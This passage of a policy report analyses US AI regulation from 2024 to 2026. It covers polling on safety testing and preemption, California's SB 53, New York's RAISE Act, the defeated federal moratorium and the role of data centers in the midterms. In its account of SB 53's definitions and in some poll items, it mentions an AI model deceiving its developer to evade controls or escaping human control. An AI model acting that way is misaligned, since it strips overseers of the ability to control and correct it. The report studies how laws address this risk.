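| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but the question wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) included no drawbacks to safety standards, the option with the highest support. Respondents read that the standards would stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control. The 71% support for mandatory tests is stronger evidence, because respondents first read that the bill would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Support for those tests was 72% among both Democrats and Republicans.

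Other pollsters also found majorities for testing in 2026, although several worked for groups with a position on AI. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a YouGov survey with the conservative Institute for Family Studies in which 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% were opposed. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that 79% of Republican voters supported government testing before release in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. Fox News, which reached about three-quarters of its 1,002 respondents by telephone, also found that voters ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. The majority for oversight is therefore unlikely to result from one advocate's use of an opt-in panel.

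### Briefings, institutions and verified voters

People who have just heard of a proposal might change their minds if they knew more. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to allow for this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey of registered voters. Each person read a short briefing on a proposal and judged arguments for and against it before recommending what elected officials should do.

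The Program for Public Consultation repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, after experts from each side had reviewed the text. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79% favored a government test before companies could use certain AI programs, 78% favored audits, and 74% favored requiring companies to disclose training information if the government asked for it. All three figures were within two points of those from 2024.

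In a Program for Public Consultation (2025) survey, majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against testing and audits convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. This is good evidence that support holds up when people hear both sides, although the questionnaire introduced the subject with a list of things AI programs had done wrong.

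The results are harder to apply to compute thresholds because the Maryland proposals concern programs that make decisions about hiring, lending, health care and welfare. These programs may need very little compute. The proposals are more like the EU's rules on high-risk uses than like SB 1047.

A survey by RAND, a research organization, shows that people can support oversight in general without agreeing on who should provide it. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults on RAND's standing panel in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher, and 48% gave it a ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any single institution. The paper treats that answer as having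 no opinion, though some people may have meant that they trusted none of the candidates. Because the list had no "not sure" option, the data can't be used to separate the two groups.

For *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), Verasight checked its 2,840 respondents against commercial voter files, because people in online panels may not be the voters they claim to be. Of these respondents, 57% wanted significant government regulation of AI, 34% wanted some and 9% wanted very little. Support for significant regulation was highest among primary voters, at 71%. But when Verasight asked who should be mainly responsible for AI safety, 43% named the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body.

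This appears to contradict the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. The results differ partly because Verasight offered a third choice. The word "responsible" probably matters too, since someone can hold carmakers responsible for safe cars and still want the government to run crash tests.

Outside the United States, the best-designed study so far is a seven-country experiment from December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. Each proposal combined a goal (innovation or safety), a regulator (governments or companies) and a level (national or international). This method, called a conjoint experiment, varies the features independently to measure how much each one affects people's choices.

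People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time. Who regulated and whether the rules were national or international mattered less, with gaps about a quarter as large. Americans preferred government regulation to company self-regulation but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. When respondents rated the proposals one at a time, even those with the less popular features scored above the middle of the scale on average, which suggests that most people wanted some regulation.

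### Whether states should be allowed to regulate

Federal law could displace state thresholds, which is known as preemption. Polls on preemption produce even more contradictory headlines than polls on testing.

In the June 2026 survey, 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, and 20% would let states set their own rules. Another 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a law. The AI Policy Institute adds this 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could instead add it to the 16% and claim that 66% would accept federal rules replacing state ones once Congress acts. The question left unclear whether states would have to stop regulating at that point, so the results don't clearly support either conclusion.

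Interest groups have mostly asked about the part of the issue that suits them. TechNet (2025), a technology trade association, reported that 69% of voters thought a single national standard was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 59% opposed a provision in the 2025 budget bill to block state AI rules for ten years, and that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate. These results are compatible, because a voter can want one national standard and still object to removing state rules before it exists.

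The order of questions matters too. Respondents to Rosenblatt's survey read that SB 1047 would cost California jobs just before they were asked whether the federal government or the states were better placed to handle AI safety. On that question, 51% chose the federal government and 25% chose the states. A month later, the survey that Ball helped write asked whether California should lead if Congress did not act, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only federal rules.

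### Answers from people who have no opinion

Political scientists have worried for decades about how many survey answers reflect real opinions. In the 1960s Philip Converse studied survey interviews conducted with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The totals barely changed, but many individuals switched sides between interviews without any pattern. Converse concluded that most of them had no opinion and were answering almost at random, and he called such answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen later objected that vague questions could produce the same switching among people who did have views.

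The Maryland results on AI were steady from 2024 to 2025, but the two surveys drew separate samples, so nobody knows whether the people who favored testing in one year would have favored it in the next.

There is good reason to suspect that many people polled have no real opinion on the technical details. A Caltech survey found that only 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers. In a poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Few respondents who had not heard of Anthropic or had no opinion of Altman can have had a view on which developers should report to the government.

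In the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 survey, respondents were less certain when the questions were more specific. Only 20% were unsure whether to require safety measures for advanced models, but 34% were unsure about the proposed Frontier Model Division. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% said their legislators should vote for it, and 38% didn't know. A later question asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, and the published results show no "not sure" answer. Those three opinions account for 99% of respondents, so people who had been unsure on earlier questions apparently picked an answer when they had to.

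Random answers alone can't explain large majorities, however, because they pull the result toward an even split. Undecided respondents would inflate a large majority only if something pushed them toward "support." If 30 out of 100 respondents chose between "support" and "oppose" by chance, they would add about 15 to each side, so a poll that found 79% support would have 64 supporters among the other 70.

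Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, can skew poll results. In an American experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. A majority of each group agreed.

The June 2026 survey has three items of this type, on an "off switch" for the most powerful systems, congressional action on the risk of losing control of AI, and proof of control before companies build AI smarter than humans. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each. In the same survey, support for single proposals was between 55% and 71% when respondents saw arguments from both sides. Some of that difference must come from the subjects, since an off switch is easy to like, but the lower range is a better guide to opinion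 on legislation.

People don't agree to everything, though. In *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), a small survey of 300 working adults in three states, majorities supported 17 of 18 proposals, but only 38% would slow the overall pace of AI development. Verasight found more support for significant regulation of AI than of social media, casinos or stock trading. Agreement bias should have affected answers about each industry about equally, so it can't explain the difference.

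A forced-choice question removes most agreement bias because it asks people to pick between two positions instead of approving one. But the pollster still chooses the alternative, which can change the result. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a local ban on data centers and data centers with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Only 38% chose it when the alternative was data centers with safety rules. Similarly, required review might get less support against a well-funded system of independent audits than it did against voluntary review.

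Poll questions that offer a choice are also more useful to legislators when they mention a drawback. America's New Majority Project found in 2024 that mentioning the risk of China taking the lead reduced support for limits on AI development, though most Americans still wanted limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked 1,741 registered voters directly about that trade-off, and they still preferred rules.

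Poll sponsors influence polling through all these choices and by deciding what to release. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber's result appeared in a political newsletter before the Chamber published the question. The bill's sponsors publicized their best numbers, including 80% support in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Neither side had any reason to publish a survey that went badly, so an average of the released polls would not be neutral.

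### From "test powerful AI" to 10^26

No published poll or experiment appears to have asked people about a particular compute threshold or compared two thresholds, but a few have asked about related measures. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in its *2025 Poll Results* (2025) that 76% supported monitoring large compute clusters. The AI Policy Institute's poll on President Biden's 2023 order, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's...*, asked about training runs as well as the order as a whole. In that poll, 71% thought the testing and monitoring of "large, powerful AI training runs" was important and should be stronger, while 10% thought it restricted companies too much. The question had no answer option for people who were content with the order's requirements.

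The most relevant poll on reporting duties is from Massachusetts. The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* presented nine items from a proposed state law, including reporting requirements and public disclosure. At least 77% of voters supported each item. Only 13% thought AI companies should mostly enforce their own rules.

Concluding from results like these that voters support the 10^26 threshold requires several assumptions. A respondent who favors testing "the most powerful AI systems" accepts that a rule can treat some systems differently, which supports having some kind of threshold. But the answer leaves open whether compute, cost or test results should decide which systems count, and how many developers the rule should cover. Someone who backed testing in 2024 might have been surprised that no known model then exceeded 10^26 operations.

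Supporters of the European threshold and of the American one could both cite the same 71% support for mandatory testing, since the question would have been worded the same for either threshold. People who want a power to block releases and people who want only reports could also cite it.

Some of the 46% who opposed SB 1047 in Rosenblatt's survey might have supported the actual bill. They had read about fines for small start-ups, but the bill exempted such companies. Their answers are weak evidence that people care which companies a rule covers, even if they have no view on how to measure a model.

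Researchers could test this with Lundgren and Tallberg's method, varying the number of companies covered, the measure that decides coverage, and the duty itself, and explaining each in plain language. If people's choices hardly changed when a rule covered 50 companies instead of five, polls would not help legislators choose between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26.

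## 2025: narrower state laws and the failed federal ban on them

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both used the 10^26 threshold, which Newsom had criticized in 2024 for overlooking smaller models. SB 53 excludes just as many models, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Wiener dropped most of the requirements that SB 1047 would have placed on developers above the threshold, including the ban on releasing dangerous models and the yearly audits. New York and Illinois had followed with related laws by July 2026. Meanwhile, Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to stop states from enforcing such laws.

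### The experts' advice on whom to cover

The experts whom Newsom enlisted when he vetoed SB 1047 published their final report in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues sorted the possible tests for deciding which developers a law covers into four groups:

| What the test measures | Example | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, revenue | Misses small firms with powerful models and can include big firms that are only trying out AI |
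| The cost of building the model | Training compute | Needs frequent updates and ignores how people use the model |
| The model's abilities | Results on hacking tests | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of business users | Nobody knows it before release, and developers of open models may never know it |

Their default advice was to choose a criterion that fits the law's purpose. Legislators can use revenue or number of employees to spare start-ups, but should look at test results for a dangerous ability if they want to prevent its misuse.

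They also warned against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, citing a New York City law. It requires employers to publish audits of some hiring software, but each employer judges whether its own software counts. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18, and could not tell which of the others were breaking the law. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because outsiders can't measure a training run unless they monitor the computers.

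The report was most skeptical of general tests of company size, which it called "generally undesirable" for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all look small if a law measured size by number of employees. Three months later, the Legislature passed a bill meant to carry out the report's recommendations, but it included a test of company size.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. In March 2025 it proposed protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a public computing cluster for researchers. A Senate committee analysis from that month, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists 12 supporting organizations and no opponents. Wiener added the safety disclosures in July. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts' emphasis on transparency may have given him the "green light".

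The final definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, create two groups of developers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes fine-tuning and other later training, which closes the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos had found in Biden's order.

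Under the law, a company with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases the model, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. A company with $200 billion in revenue that stops at 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties. A start-up that uses 10^24 operations to adapt someone else's 3 × 10^26 model also appears to have none, because a company must itself have used the required amount of computing to be a frontier developer.

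Large frontier developers have to do much more. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

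The law leaves the standards to each company, which chooses its own evaluation thresholds and writes its own framework. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking that framework. A company that writes a stricter framework therefore takes on more legal risk, although one that publishes a weak framework exposes itself to criticism.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

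Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines the term narrowly, so a developer has to report the theft of a model's parameters only if it leads to death or injury. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe.

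Outsiders can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, and members of the public can report incidents. But California's public records law does not cover the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state every three months. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymous totals. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, outsiders can raise a fire alarm if a company publishes a poor framework, but they will rarely learn that an incident report was late or missing.

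### The amendments of September 5

SB 53 lost several of its stronger provisions between July, when the Assembly's privacy committee first approved it, and September:

| | July version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
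| Risk assessments for models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The committee's staff said these changes answered opponents' concerns. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, also says the technology industry was partly responsible for a late change that reduced the detail companies must provide. The new text appeared on September 5, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows both chambers had passed it by September 13. The staff warned that some groups on the committee's list might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

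The provisions that survived were ones the largest developers could easily accept, which is close to what Culpepper would predict for a complex bill that few people are watching. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill a few days before it passed, told the committee that the law would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed. It said it still wanted the law because companies under competitive pressure might otherwise cut back their voluntary disclosures.

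The new revision clause is weaker than the experts had recommended. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. The department can recommend a test based on what models can do, but the definitions will change only if legislators pass another bill.

### Regulating firms or models

California's Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet used the experts' report against SB 53 in a joint letter. They quoted the report's warning about company size and argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They wrote that small firms can also build dangerous models and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

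DeepSeek is poor evidence against the revenue test, because the compute test excludes its V3 model whatever the company's revenue is. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10^26. The example is better evidence against relying on that threshold.

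The revenue test matters more for a laboratory with plenty of investors but few customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would not have to publish a safety framework, even though it could easily afford to write one.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, who had helped write the September 2024 poll on SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gave a better reason for regulating firms than sparing start-ups. They argued that some of the most serious risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, such as how well it protects unreleased models and whether it lets them do its research. A company may also have many models and change them constantly, so a rule about one training run can miss much of what it does. They suggested using a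 company's spending on AI research and development to decide whether to regulate it. A company at the frontier would find it hard to reduce that spending without falling behind.

The main reply is that spending and revenue don't measure whether a particular model is dangerous, and can be hard to attribute in a conglomerate with many other businesses. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by testing both revenue and training compute. A bank with $100 billion in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a model above 10^26 operations, so the experts' worry about including big companies from other industries hardly applies, though their worry about missing small companies still does. A spending test would deal with the well-funded laboratory better than a revenue test, but neither would help with a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

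The revenue test also has a political advantage, because a founder whose company earns $5 million a year can see at once that a $500 million test excludes it. In 2024, Wiener's supporters had to explain compute costs to convince start-ups that SB 1047 did not cover them.

### New York's bill and New York's law

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. An earlier version, S6953-A, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Legislators dropped that version's annual outside audits and whistleblower protections before the final vote.

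The early text dealt with distillation more directly than the European guidelines or SB 53. It counted a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs as a frontier model too, however little compute the smaller model used. The spending test still applied, so a start-up that had distilled one model cheaply would not have been covered. The text also required developers to report the theft of a model's parameters if the theft was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, whereas California requires a report only after somebody has been hurt.

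Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide whether to sign the RAISE Act. She signed it that December after legislative leaders promised to amend it in the next session, a common arrangement in New York. The Legislature passed the agreed changes in 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue and a frontier model |
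| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Most of these changes brought the law closer to SB 53. According to press reports that December, Hochul first proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with California's text. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office to oversee developers. California had removed such an office from SB 1047 in 2024 and never restored it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

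The June vote is therefore weak evidence about the law New York ended up with. Large majorities of legislators approved a ban on releasing dangerous models, but six months later the governor's staff and the bill's sponsors removed it in private negotiations. Technology companies had an obvious reason to concentrate on the governor, as they had in California in 2024. This time, the governor used the threat of a veto to rewrite the bill.

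### The return of audits

Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires annual audits, which makes it the main exception to the trend toward weaker duties. An audit gives outsiders some assurance that a company is following its published framework. Neither California nor New York requires an independent check on whether companies do so.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two bills on those who would check AI models. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, provided for state-approved private organizations to certify AI models. AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. Both address a practical objection to the audits in SB 1047, that there were few qualified auditors of frontier models. Required audits can achieve little if developers can hire the least demanding firm.

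### Less publicity, but not always more votes

SB 53 had fewer organized opponents than SB 1047. The committee's September 2025 list for SB 53 has five opponents and four groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended. The June 2024 list for SB 1047 has 19 opponents and two such groups. More than 50 organizations supported SB 53. Many were AI safety groups, as with SB 1047, but the list also includes the University of California, several labor unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction.

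Children's groups supported SB 53 even though it has no special protections for children. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom in support. They compared the bill to the guardrails that social media had lacked in its early years, a comparison parents could understand without knowing anything about training compute.

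News outlets disagree about what the large companies wanted. GovTech describes Meta and OpenAI as among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents and mentions a surge of lobbying late in the session. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that Meta called the new law "a positive step" and that OpenAI welcomed it as a path toward harmony with federal rules. Neither company is on the committee's list of opponents. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can let its trade association oppose a popular bill and then praise the law once it is signed. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members included some of the large companies, urged Newsom to veto the bill.

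The well-known figures from the 2024 debate mostly stayed out of this one. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as good for both business and safety, and praised its "commonsense guardrails".

The votes changed less than the publicity:

| | First Senate vote | Vote in the Assembly | Final Senate vote |
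|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 32–1 | 48–16 | 30–9 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 37–0 | 59–7 | 29–8 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Not applicable | 119–22 | 58–1 |

The count given above for the final Senate vote on SB 1047 is uncertain, because LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records it as 29–9. With either count, SB 53 did hardly any better in the California Senate than SB 1047, which was much more demanding and more famous. SB 53 did better in the Assembly, where votes against fell by more than half. The 37–0 vote on SB 53 in May came before the disclosure rules were in the bill, so it can't be compared with the 32–1 vote on SB 1047.

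These figures suggest that legislators' votes were never the main obstacle in California. SB 1047 had comfortable majorities even at the height of the dispute, when it received 15 minutes of floor time in the Assembly and two in the Senate, according to Digital Democracy. Its fate depended on the governor, who signed only the narrower bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it leaves out smaller models, as SB 1047 did. The bills differ in the duties they impose above the threshold, which supports the view that companies, and perhaps Newsom, cared more about penalties and blocked releases than about the threshold itself. But by then Newsom also had the experts' report to rely on, and the federal government had shown no sign of passing its own law.

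### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the year's main budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions, with exceptions such as general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The moratorium would have covered the RAISE Act and SB 53, along with dozens of existing laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software. Supporters, including Andreessen Horowitz, argued that start-ups could not comply with 50 different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China.

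The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Twelve days later, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known about the moratorium, which was on pages 278 and 279, and would have voted against the bill if she had known. Arnold's account of omnibus bills fits this episode well, including his warning that someone may later tell voters what their representatives approved.

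Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority, but they require everything in it to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

By then the opposition was large and politically mixed. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May, defending state laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, fake election material, spam calls and software that sets rents. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed their own letter, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate leaders to remove the provision. Common Sense Media and parents who blamed chatbots for harming their children also campaigned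 against it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had particular reasons to object. Her state had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to copy musicians' voices, and she had spent years on a federal bill to protect children online. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Children's groups argued that companies would use this phrase to attack the laws the exemption was supposed to protect, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day.

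Before dawn on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The margin overstates how much senators disliked the moratorium, since even Cruz voted to remove it once he could see that he had lost. Any senator who privately favored it had no reason to go on record for a provision that was about to be removed.

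Still, the outcome is good evidence for Culpepper's claim about publicity. The moratorium passed the House when few people were paying attention and failed within six weeks of becoming well known, despite strong support from business. The outcome fits the Secret Congress theory only partly, because publicity defeated the proposal but united the parties in the Senate instead of dividing them.

### The defense bill and the executive order

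Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. President Trump called for a single federal standard, either in the defense bill or in separate legislation. Attorneys general and state legislators sent new letters opposing preemption, and Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also objected. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for preemption.

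Trump was much more visible in this second attempt than in the first, so the Secret Congress theory would predict a split along party lines. Most Democrats did oppose the ban, but enough Republicans continued to resist it that their leaders could not include it.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. It could not cancel state laws, which only Congress or the courts can do, so it used other forms of pressure:

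- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws that it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting standard that would displace state ones.
- The president's advisers had to draft a bill to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

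A leaked draft of the order had criticized California's new disclosure law, SB 53, as burdensome, but the signed version named only a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. SB 53 took effect on schedule on January 1, 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order, so the threat did not discourage New York. It may have encouraged her to bring the law closer to California's, since one of the main complaints was about inconsistent state rules.

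### What the moratorium's opponents were defending

Hardly any of the public campaign against the moratorium was about compute thresholds. The attorneys general wrote about deepfakes and rent-setting algorithms, the governors about state authority, and Blackburn about children and musicians. The closest thing to a prominent defense of rules for frontier developers was a June essay in the *New York Times* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which he called a ten-year ban too blunt and proposed a federal requirement that developers publish safety tests.

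One reason is that when the Senate voted, no state had a law in force with a 10^26 threshold to defend. The RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's decision, and SB 53 still covered only whistleblowers and a computing cluster. Encode, a sponsor of both of Wiener's bills, campaigned against the moratorium, but even a group that wanted to protect future threshold laws had good reason to talk about existing laws that people already liked. The polls on preemption were another reason to do so, because their questions were about state laws in general and never about thresholds.

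Threshold laws survived in 2025 because the proposed federal ban would also have blocked much more popular state laws. Being grouped with other measures had the opposite effect on Biden's reporting rule, which ended that January when Trump revoked the entire executive order containing it.

That protection would disappear if Congress separated the two kinds of law, and supporters of preemption have already tried to do so. The deal between Blackburn and Cruz would have exempted child safety laws while blocking state rules on frontier developers. Trump's order similarly directed his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety. If a federal bill credibly exempted those laws, many of the attorneys general and parents' groups that defeated the moratorium would have less reason to fight. The defense of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would then depend mainly on their sponsors, the AI safety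 groups and whichever developers preferred the state laws to the federal alternative. Developers faced that choice again in 2026 with the FRONTIER Act.

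## 2026: incidents, data centers and the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, after many of their candidates campaigned against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll from October in which less than 1% of voters considered AI and data centers the most important issue in that vote. Both results can be accurate, because a voter can consider data centers a major factor without considering them the most important issue.

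### How far AI's salience rose

The main exit poll in 2024 did not offer AI as an issue, so there is no earlier figure to compare with NBC's 56%. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-aligned firm, provides better evidence of a trend. It has people choose between issues, which stops them from calling everything important. In January 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) put AI 30th out of 40 in March, still rising faster than any other issue, though an issue near the bottom has more room to rise than one near the top.

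AI hardly appeared when voters answered in their own words. In February, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue and sorted their answers into categories. Climate had its own category, with 1% of answers, but AI did not. The economy category, the largest at 31%, could include some worries about AI.

By October, several pollsters were asking about AI by name. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives ratings for 16 issues. Gallup asked about 11, and the economy, health care and the war in Iran ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked what the next Congress should do, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

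| Poll, autumn 2026 | What voters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena | Chose the most important issue in their vote | Less than 1% for AI and data centers |
| Gallup | Rated the importance of 11 issues | AI and data centers 10th |
| Pew | Rated the importance of 16 issues | AI "very important" to 44%, 11th |
| AP-NORC | Rated priorities for the next Congress | New AI laws a high priority for about 40% |
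| NBC exit poll | Rated how much AI and data centers affected their vote | Crucial or major factor for 56% |

The NBC figure is the highest partly because voters could call several issues crucial. The Cato Institute notes AI came last in several of NBC's exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. Pew's ratings have the same limitation. AI's 44% is almost level with gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%), but many more people have probably cast a vote because of abortion.

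The question also combined two subjects, so a voter who opposed a data center on nearby farmland and one who feared that a model could help build a weapon would have given the same answer. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how many voters had rules for developers in mind. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the two networks have shared exit polls at past elections.

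The AP-NORC question comes closest to measuring demand for legislation. About 40% of registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, roughly the same share as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. About 80% wanted lowering the cost of living to be a high priority. The question didn't specify which AI laws, so voters who wanted them may have been thinking of chatbots for children or fake videos rather than technical rules.

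### Data centers and electricity bills

In January 2026, 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centers, 50% had heard a little and 25% had heard nothing, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In an earlier Navigator Research poll, 36% of respondents supported building a data center in their own community, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure, according to E&E News' *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*.

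The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* gives the best measure of what happened next, because the center asked the question twice. The share of adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% by the summer. Figures from different pollsters don't combine into a reliable trend. Gallup had already found 71% opposed in early March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), but it asked specifically about AI data centers, and almost everyone in its results took a side.

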